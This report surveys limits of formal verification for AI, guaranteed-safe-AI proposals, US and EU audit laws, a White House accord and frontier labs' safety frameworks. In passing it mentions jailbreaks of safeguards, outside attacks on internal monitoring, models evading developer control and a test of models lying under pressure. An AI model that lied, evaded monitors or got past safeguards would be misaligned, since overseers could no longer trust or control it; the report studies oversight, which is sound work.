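This is not enough, because 0.4 is below 0.45. But the true minimum is 0.6. The calculation gives a lower figure because it combines the lowest *h₁* with the highest *h₂*, and no single pair of pixels produces both. The program can split the range of *a* in half and repeat the calculation on each half. This shows that *y* is at least 0.5 in both halves, so the proof succeeds.

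In a large network, this overestimate grows from layer to layer until the range is too wide to be useful. Splitting the problem into cases helps, but the number of cases grows very quickly. If 50 neurons (units like *h₁* and *h₂*) could each be either zero or positive, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations.

Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* puts the limit at about one million neurons in specialized cases, but this figure is only a rough guide because it comes from an undated summary on a website. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has about 6.7 million comparable units and recalculates all of them for every token, so a proof about prompts of 1,000 tokens would have to cover about 6.7 billion values.

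Proving robustness would also show little about whether a language model is safe. A slightly brighter photograph still shows the same object, but changing one word of a request can reverse its meaning. Even a perfectly robust model could consistently give dangerous instructions.

Another approach tries to shorten proofs by using an understanding of how a network works. Gross and colleagues developed it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small networks that pick the largest of several numbers. The simplest way to prove how accurate such a network is would be to run it on every possible input, which takes about 16.8 million runs for four numbers between 1 and 64. If researchers have found that the network works by paying most attention to the largest number, a proof can check how strongly it attends to each number and skip most of the combinations.

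*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which a verifier program takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a level of accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. A good explanation gives a shorter proof or a better guarantee, so the method also tests how good the explanation is.

Gross and colleagues studied only single-layer networks that lacked some of the standard parts of a language model. The main obstacle to extending the work to larger models is what they call "compounding structureless errors". The proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, and these assumptions add up. The researchers suggest that future work might estimate typical behavior instead, which could work on larger models but would no longer provide a guarantee.

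### Why is there no proof that a model won't help build a weapon?

Nobody has an accepted specification of the claim that a model "will not help anyone build a biological weapon", so a better proof method would not be enough to prove it. A specification has to sort every possible response into allowed or forbidden, but whether a response helps someone build a weapon depends on what that person already knows, what equipment they have and what they do next. Instructions for growing bacteria could help a vaccine laboratory or an attacker. An attacker could also combine several answers that are harmless on their own.

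An engineer could choose a more precise requirement, such as that the model never outputs any of 1,000 listed DNA sequences. A simple program could enforce this, and a proof could show that the program works. But an attacker could ask for a sequence in two halves, or for advice that contains no sequence. The engineer could instead require that a safety classifier approve every response, but the guarantee would then be no better than the classifier, as with Llama Guard 3.

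No frontier developer appears to use formal proof in its current safety framework to support claims about its models' behavior. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on capability tests, safeguards and the judgement of their staff and outside reviewers.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that developers of very capable AI should have to meet a higher standard than this. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests can find dangerous behavior but cannot show that there is none. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a long record of safe operation is good evidence only while conditions stay the same. For example, a self-driving car might drive a million miles safely, but other drivers could then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

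Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. They propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including how uncertain those effects are.
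- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society would decide this collectively.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee could be an absolute proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

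Suppose an AI system steers a warehouse robot. The world model assumes that the brakes work at once and slow the robot by at least 2 meters per second every second, and that nobody steps out less than 1 meter ahead of it. The specification is that the robot never hits anyone. At speed *v*, the robot stops within *v*²/4 meters, so the verifier can prove the specification for any controller that keeps the speed below 2 meters per second, even if nobody understands how the AI chooses its route.

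Now suppose spilled water makes the brakes half as effective. At 1.9 meters per second, the robot needs about 1.8 meters to stop and could hit somebody, even though the proof is valid. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to use cautious assumptions. If the world model had been built for the weaker brakes, the speed limit would have been about 1.4 meters per second, making the robot safer but slower.

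### Can anyone model the world well enough?

A warehouse robot with a cautious world model is still useful, but critics doubt that the same approach can work for the dangers that worry people most. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, considers what it would take to model how biology affects people. Scientists still do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and an accurate model would also need quantum chemistry. The speaker compares the demand for such a model to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

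Other critics add that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a proof could start from. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the current state of the world. In the warehouse, a cautious model can make up for missing knowledge by assuming that the brakes are weak. In biology, a model that assumed the worst about everything unknown might rule out almost every useful answer.

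Defenders of the approach reply that past difficulties are a poor guide, because AI is becoming much better at mathematics and society will soon face far more capable attackers. They also argue that engineers can design systems to make proofs easier. Chip designers already do this for some components, such as division circuits, but they still rely on simulation to check whole chips. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once or defining harm separately for each setting.

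The critics' case is stronger for general-purpose chatbots, whose answers can affect almost anything, than for systems with a limited job. Another objection in the talk is that developers who restricted themselves to provable systems would lose out to competitors who did not. A law that applied to every developer could reduce this problem, but only if governments could enforce it across borders.

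Since 2024, AI-written proofs have strengthened one part of the programme, the verifier. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, and Keles thinks this has now happened. But most of the progress has been in writing proofs, and Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models, the two components that the critics doubted most.

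*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn a world model, a model of their surroundings, in a form that others can analyze formally, and update it from experience. It cites earlier research in which the error of learned models could be measured. This is still a research agenda, and it is hard to see how such a model would get enough data about rare disasters. Andrews and Zhang's agents could compare their model of CPython with the real program tens of thousands of times. But to check a model of how a new pathogen spreads, researchers would need experiments that are slow and sometimes too dangerous to carry out.

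## What do laws and pledges require outsiders to check?

No U.S. law yet requires frontier developers to let outsiders audit their safety claims. Illinois will be the first state to require this, starting January 1, 2028. Until then, American law mostly requires developers to publish statements and report serious incidents, and outside checks usually depend on a pledge or a private agreement.

### Disclosure in California and New York

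California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws follow the same template as Illinois's, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

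The laws address catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as those in which a model helps with a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's control.

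A large developer must publish a safety framework. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risks. The report can be part of the system card. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework.

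The developer only has to describe its use of outside evaluators. Its framework must explain its approach to using third parties, and its transparency report must state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

The checking therefore falls to public officials. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York may get fewer tips from employees because its RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

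Ziosi and colleagues, who support California's approach, call SB 53 a first step. They want the state to strengthen its pool of evaluators and ensure the government hears enough about serious incidents. They expect early decisions, such as how detailed a framework must be, to shape how California manages these risks for years.

### The Illinois audit

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats most of the duties in California's and New York's laws and adds a yearly independent audit.

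The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. But no state body licenses auditors or approves the developer's choice. The law thus lets companies choose and pay their own auditors, as companies did in Gujarat when auditors filed so many false reports.

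The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risks, and that bans false statements. Checking compliance with the ban could be the most useful part of the audit, because an auditor can't judge whether a statement about risk is misleading without looking at the evidence behind it. The mandatory audit does not directly cover the duty to report incidents to the state or the protections for whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

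The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. It can see what a company has cut from a public document, as METR could with Anthropic's Risk Report. The developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not mention access to the models themselves. It describes a review of compliance rather than an evaluation of what a model can do, though an auditor could argue that it needs to run some tests.

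The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the methods of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have
- the lead auditor's signature

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a broad summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It can redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive a redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact that version too.

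The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A developer must "annually retain" an auditor from 2028, and the 30 days start only when the report arrives. The public might not see the first reports until well into 2028 or later.

A bad report does not stop the developer from releasing or using a model. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and can do so if the developer skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a false statement. A court can then fine the developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit (AAL-2) would cost $1 million or more, so a developer could save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine, although the bad publicity would probably cost it more than the audit or the fine.

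Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It suggests companies review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. This is ordinary legal advice, but an auditor will learn less from a company that prepares its records with a lawsuit in mind.

### Which Illinois duties start in 2027?

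Published guides disagree about when the Act's duties begin. Cooley gives January 1, 2028 for the whole law. Davis Wright Tremaine puts the ownership disclosures and whistleblower duties in 2027, but lists transparency reports and incident reports among the duties that begin in 2028. Under its final section, the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so any duty without a date of its own begins then, which settles most of the disagreement.

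| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| File a statement naming the developer's owners and contacts | January 1, 2027 |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | January 1, 2027 |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | January 1, 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Make no materially false statements, and protect whistleblowers | January 1, 2027 |
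| Publish a safety framework and follow it | January 1, 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large developer, if later |

In 2027 a large developer's transparency report must summarize risk assessments made under its framework, although Illinois does not require the developer to have a framework until 2028. This gap matters little in practice because California already requires a framework.

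Illinois may also accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. California and New York do not set this condition. If Congress passed a law such as the draft Great American AI Act without an equivalent audit requirement, developers would still have to comply with Illinois's law unless Congress also overrode it.

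### California's rules for auditors

California has begun to regulate auditors before requiring any audits. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a way for the state to recognize expert auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a public register.

Under SB 813, an auditor can apply to become an *independent verification organization* (IVO). The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff and manages its conflicts of interest. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, if the amount does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, for instance over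 a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". An IVO must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but the law does not require it to publish its findings about a company.

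AB 1405 has more force. By January 1, 2029, the agency must open an online register where the public can look up auditors and report misconduct. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general.

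The limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to the official digest, the final version bars an auditor from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit. It also bars audits by anyone whose financial or business ties would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor who hopes for a job with the company could still audit it leniently and apply the week after signing the report.

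MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and thinks more requirements will follow. The statutory dates fall after 2027, and Illinois developers will have to hire auditors a year before California must open its register. Virginia may act sooner. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law for auditors, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

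### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. The code goes further on outside testing of the models themselves than any American law now in force.

A company that signs the Code's safety chapter promises to test its model internally and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. The evaluators should get adequate access, which may include a version with few safeguards. There are two exceptions. The company can do without outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody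 qualified. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The company makes the first judgement about both exceptions. With so few organizations able to assess a frontier model, the second could apply often.

The company sends a detailed report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office. The company has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may not learn what the evaluators found. However, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to fine companies that break the AI Act's rules on these models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the highest fine for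 a single violation in Illinois.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to monitor the risks of its models and set up controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings and the company's response. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

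The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
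| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Outsiders could check most of these items only if the companies published more. A company could meet the second commitment by signing a contract with an auditor, which is easy to announce. But the auditor has no deadline, as Stan points out, and the December list does not require anyone to publish the findings. The last item is even looser, because a company that aims to hold a meeting and then postpones it has arguably still met the commitment.

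Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, made a more basic criticism before the dates were set: the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do it, but the December dates did not address the objection.

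The accord also specifies no penalty, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". A company that failed to hire an auditor would probably face embarrassment, trouble with the administration and perhaps a lawsuit over a misleading public promise.

Supporters see the accord as a way to win public trust. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said at the White House that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the administration was considering whether to give the agreement legal force. Desai, too, calls the accord encouraging for an industry that has largely evaluated its own technology. The accord is also quick, since all six companies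 will have an auditor a year before Illinois requires one if they meet the first deadline.

The value of this depends on whom a company hires. Mowshowitz thought even OpenAI's six-week pilot plausibly satisfied the accord. A company could also hire an accounting firm to confirm that certain documents exist. The December list would count either arrangement as having an external auditor.

Outsiders know even less about a separate federal arrangement. An executive order of June 2, 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the government confidentially reviews frontier models. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the framework. Without its text, outsiders can't tell what a review covers or what passing one would mean.

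### Who should license and pay the auditors?

Proposals from 2026 differ on this question. Under the IVO model, the government licenses private auditors it judges competent and independent, and a developer chooses and pays one of them. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, sponsored SB 813.

The bill lost much of its content before its final version. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version that would have created a state commission to set two standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and a more demanding one for advanced safety. IVOs would have assessed companies against the advanced standard. Technology trade associations opposed the bill, and the final version has neither the commission nor the two standards.

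A voluntary system also needs to give developers a reason to take part. The first version of SB 813, in 2025, would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. Critics can point out that a weak certificate would then harm victims by making it harder for them to win compensation. Under the enacted law, a court may consider an audit that followed a recognized standard, but the audit does not decide the case.

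Anthropic wants the evaluation to be mandatory. Its Advanced AI Framework, released in June 2026 and quoted at length in the committee's analysis, would require large developers to regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, starting within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer. It would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, use the developer's most capable models and question the company.

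The evaluator would then publish a review covering how rigorous the risk report is, whether the company's redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagrees with any key claim. Apart from keeping specific secrets, evaluators would generally be free to publish what they liked, including concerns about how the company behaved during the review. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have vetoed METR's misalignment review. Illinois does not guarantee its auditors access to models or this freedom to publish.

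Licensing could keep out incompetent or compliant auditors, but it could also shrink an already small field. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors and outside review of their work, but also warns against making the process too expensive for smaller developers. A license would not remove the auditor's dependence on its client. Gujarat's auditors were certified and still depended on their clients. The reformed system there assigned auditors to companies and paid them from a central fund, but neither Illinois nor SB 813 does either of these things.

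### Can a bad finding block a release?

In most of these schemes, an outside auditor can't stop a company from releasing a model. Illinois makes the developer publish a redacted report and leaves any further action to the attorney general, and California does not require an audit at all. Under the European code, the company is supposed to hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable, but it makes that decision itself, subject to the Commission's powers.

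In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared frontier models to aircraft and called for stricter rules, like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test each model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high standards. Anthropic was more cautious in 2024, when it expected the law to require testing eventually but thought the appropriate standards were not yet obvious.

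Rules for other kinds of AI offer precedents. Cooley notes that Vietnam's AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment, and that the EU's AI Act requires conformity assessments for certain high-risk systems. These rules cover systems with a known use, such as medical devices, which makes it easier to define a pass.

The main argument for a power to block releases is that publicity has had little effect so far. The Belfer Center's researchers found only one case in which an adverse finding about a frontier model led to binding action. An audit that can stop a release would also put more of the company's money at risk, since delaying a profitable model by two weeks could cost far more than $3 million.

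The main argument against it is that the tests are not good enough, since a test that is useful as a warning may still be too unreliable to use as a veto. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and finds little agreement about which risks matter most.

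Suppose that 5 of 100 models are too dangerous to release, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but also fails 10% of the safe ones. It would block 14 models on average, and about two-thirds of them would be safe. If a second, equally accurate evaluator had to confirm each failure, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, the two would block only about five models, and about one in five of those would be safe. But they would catch only 81% of the dangerous models. Whether to require the second check depends on how bad a dangerous release would be compared with a needless delay.

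A veto would also give developers a strong reason to pressure auditors, because a bad report could delay a product worth billions. Developers have little reason to do so when they can ignore the report. The case against letting developers choose and pay their own auditors is therefore much stronger if auditors can block a release. None of the American laws and pledges in force or due to start gives auditors that power.

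### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What the company must state or do | Who checks, and with what access | What the public sees | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports | State officials, from documents and tips; no audit | Framework and transparency reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (January 1, 2027) | Much the same as California | State officials, from documents and tips; no audit | Framework and transparency reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
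| Illinois SB 315 (January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | Much the same, plus an annual audit | An auditor the company picks and pays, with all materials reasonably necessary | Framework, transparency reports, audit summary and redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by January 1, 2028) | Nothing; using an IVO is voluntary | The state checks auditors who apply to be IVOs | Criteria for IVOs | An IVO can lose its designation |
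| California AB 1405 (register due by January 1, 2029) | Nothing; the duties fall on auditors | The state can investigate registered auditors | Register of auditors | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary; fines under the AI Act since August 2, 2026) | Risk assessment and a report on each model | Outside evaluators with adequate access, with two exceptions; the Commission can also test | A summary, where necessary | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, for breaking the Act |
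| White House accord (first deadlines December 31, 2026) | Safety team, controls, external auditor, board review | An auditor the company picks; access not defined | A roadmap for controls; no duty in the December list to publish findings | No stated penalty |

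## Which safety commitments rest on the company's word today?

Most of the promises that auditors may one day check are in frameworks the companies wrote for themselves. They fall into nine kinds, and outsiders have checked parts of three: capability testing, safeguards against misuse, and monitoring of internal use. The other six, including the security of model weights and promises to stop development, still rest on the company's word.

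### The versions in force

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is at version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published on April 17. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 15, 2025, and OpenAI was still using it when it rated Astra Critical in September 2026.

Anthropic published five of the nine versions of its framework between February 24 and July 8, 2026. A reviewer checking whether the company kept its promises in that period has to compare its conduct with five different texts. OpenAI's framework has not changed for almost 20 months, but its practice has. When OpenAI described new monitoring rules in August, it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". An auditor who checked compliance with the framework alone could miss those rules.

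Anthropic and OpenAI both keep separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and deals with laws such as California's SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, while its Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law. If a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, the company could argue that the requirement doesn't cover it.

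Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, also have frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes both companies in its comparison of twelve developers. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, called for stopping development if a model reached the highest risk level and Meta could not reduce the risk. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted Meta among the companies that had weakened or abandoned such pledges.

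xAI's framework of August 2025 contained a number that outsiders could check. To be deployed, a model had to lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a public test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. That is easier to verify than most promises in longer frameworks, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. Both companies may have changed their wording since 2025.

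### The nine commitments

The table covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which received the three highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's July scorecard. "Partly audited" means an outsider has used non-public evidence to check part of the commitment at one or more of these companies. The other parts may still be self-attested.

| Commitment | Words from the companies | Evidence outsiders have had | Current tier, and why |
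|---|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Anthropic: "significant effort into investigating" the case for risk | METR's reviews, and tests by METR and government institutes | Partly audited: outsiders have checked some results, but each company sets its own thresholds |
| Safeguards against misuse | Anthropic: "equally or more robust measures over time" | Attacks by government institutes, bounty hunters and ordinary users | Partly audited: outsiders can find holes, but can't see how often attackers succeed |
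| Security of model weights | Anthropic: "a number of noteworthy security controls" | Company descriptions, and announcements that outside firms will test defenses | Self-attested: readers have no outside finding on which thieves the controls would stop |
| Internal deployment and monitoring | Anthropic: "eyes on everything" | METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring, and six days at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research | Partly audited: outsiders have tested some monitors, but not whether they cover all internal use |
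| Board and staff oversight | Anthropic: "explicit approval" by its board and trust in some cases | Published rules and company statements | Self-attested: the records of decisions are private |
| Resources for safety work | Anthropic: "the allocation of sufficient resources" | Company estimates | Self-attested: the promise has no amount to check |
| Incident reporting | Anthropic: "may provide public notice" | Reports by victims, researchers and journalists, and one outside investigation at OpenAI | Self-attested: nobody outside can confirm that a list is complete |
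| Protection of staff who raise concerns | Anthropic: "protect reporters from retaliation" | Published policies and conflicting accounts of dismissals at OpenAI | Self-attested: outsiders can't see how a company handles complaints |
| Delaying or stopping development | Anthropic: "strongly consider pausing" | Release dates, and company statements about training | Self-attested: the public can see releases but not training |

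The table shows that outsiders generally know most about testing and misuse safeguards, since they can examine the model itself, and least about what happens inside the company. Internal monitoring is the exception, because evaluators began working inside the companies in 2026. None of the nine commitments is backed by a published hardware signature, cryptographic proof or formal proof.

### Who decides whether outsiders test a model?

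None of the three companies promises in its framework to have outsiders test every new model. OpenAI involves them if it judges that a release calls for deeper testing and suitable testing is available. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's overview page, provides for outside involvement "where required or appropriate". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest edition, describes the new capability levels favourably but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

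Anthropic goes further, but it automatically requires outside review only once it concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research. It had not concluded this in August, so the rule did not require METR to review the August report. METR reviewed it anyway, as part of a wider study that Anthropic had agreed to.

The outside evidence on testing is therefore better than the frameworks guarantee, but a company could stop inviting evaluators without breaking its framework.

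Anthropic's testing rules have become harder to check. The first version of its policy set specific requirements, such as testing every three months and spending 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's capabilities. It also required a safety buffer, a factor of six in scale, so that tests would give a warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under these rules and found four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced the placeholder tasks the policy specified for testing autonomy. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

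Anthropic responded to three of the four by changing or clarifying the policy. For example, it extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. These changes were reasonable because testing methods change quickly and nobody could reliably predict how large a buffer was needed. But under the earlier version, an auditor could have checked from records whether Anthropic had used 1% of its computing power, while under the current one the auditor has to judge whether its effort was "significant".

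Applying the thresholds also takes more judgement as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI faced a similar problem with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. It added safeguards while it gathered more evidence. This was cautious, but outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for when the doubt arose.

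### Are the misuse safeguards as strong as promised?

Misuse safeguards are easier to test from outside the company because anyone with an account can try to get past them. As with capability tests, a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one, since a safeguard that stops one attack may not stop another.

Anthropic has promised that the filters that screen requests and answers will be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier set of such filters. An evaluator could test this by running the same attacks against both sets. In a related comparison, Anthropic graded its goal of finding jailbreaks better than its bounty hunters could by comparing an automated system with the results of bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11, 2026. That comparison covered only its filters for biological weapons, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards work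 against cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published when version 2 came out, objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". It does find the new structure more sensible and welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company.

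The framework doesn't specify a level of assurance, which limits what an audit could establish. Suppose a government institute breaks a filter after 40 hours of expert work. One auditor might judge that protection sufficient and another might not, and both could cite the framework. If the company had promised that no team with that level of skill could break the filter within 100 hours, the test would show that the promise had not been met.

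### Which thieves could steal the weights?

The research organization RAND grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5 by which attackers the defenses should stop. SL2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, and SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the April edition raised the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. An auditor could compare Google's defenses with that description, but readers of the framework have only Google's word that the defenses match it.

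Anthropic recommends a higher level of security than it promises to reach. It thinks the industry as a whole will probably need security roughly equal to SL4 once a model can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. But this is among the recommendations it says it "cannot commit to following", and it plans instead to fund and complete ambitious security research projects. Zinner reported Anthropic's November announcement that it had met its threshold for AI research, but readers don't know how close its security is to SL4.

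Anthropic also narrowed its security promise on May 14, 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. ASL-3 was the stricter set of protections it was about to introduce for the first time. Anthropic explained that only a small number of employees might be able to steal a model, and that misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak that worked for many users. Outsiders could dispute this reasoning because Anthropic published it, but they could not check how many employees had the necessary access.

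To support such a standard, Anthropic planned in October 2024 to require a hardware key, a written justification and another employee's approval before anyone could access the model weights. It also planned to set out fake weights as bait for intruders. But it called these plans "non-binding descriptions", so an auditor who found one of the measures missing could not report a broken promise.

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI* that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in the company's defenses, alongside its own teams. Such an exercise can improve security a great deal, but unless the findings become public, customers will know only that it took place.

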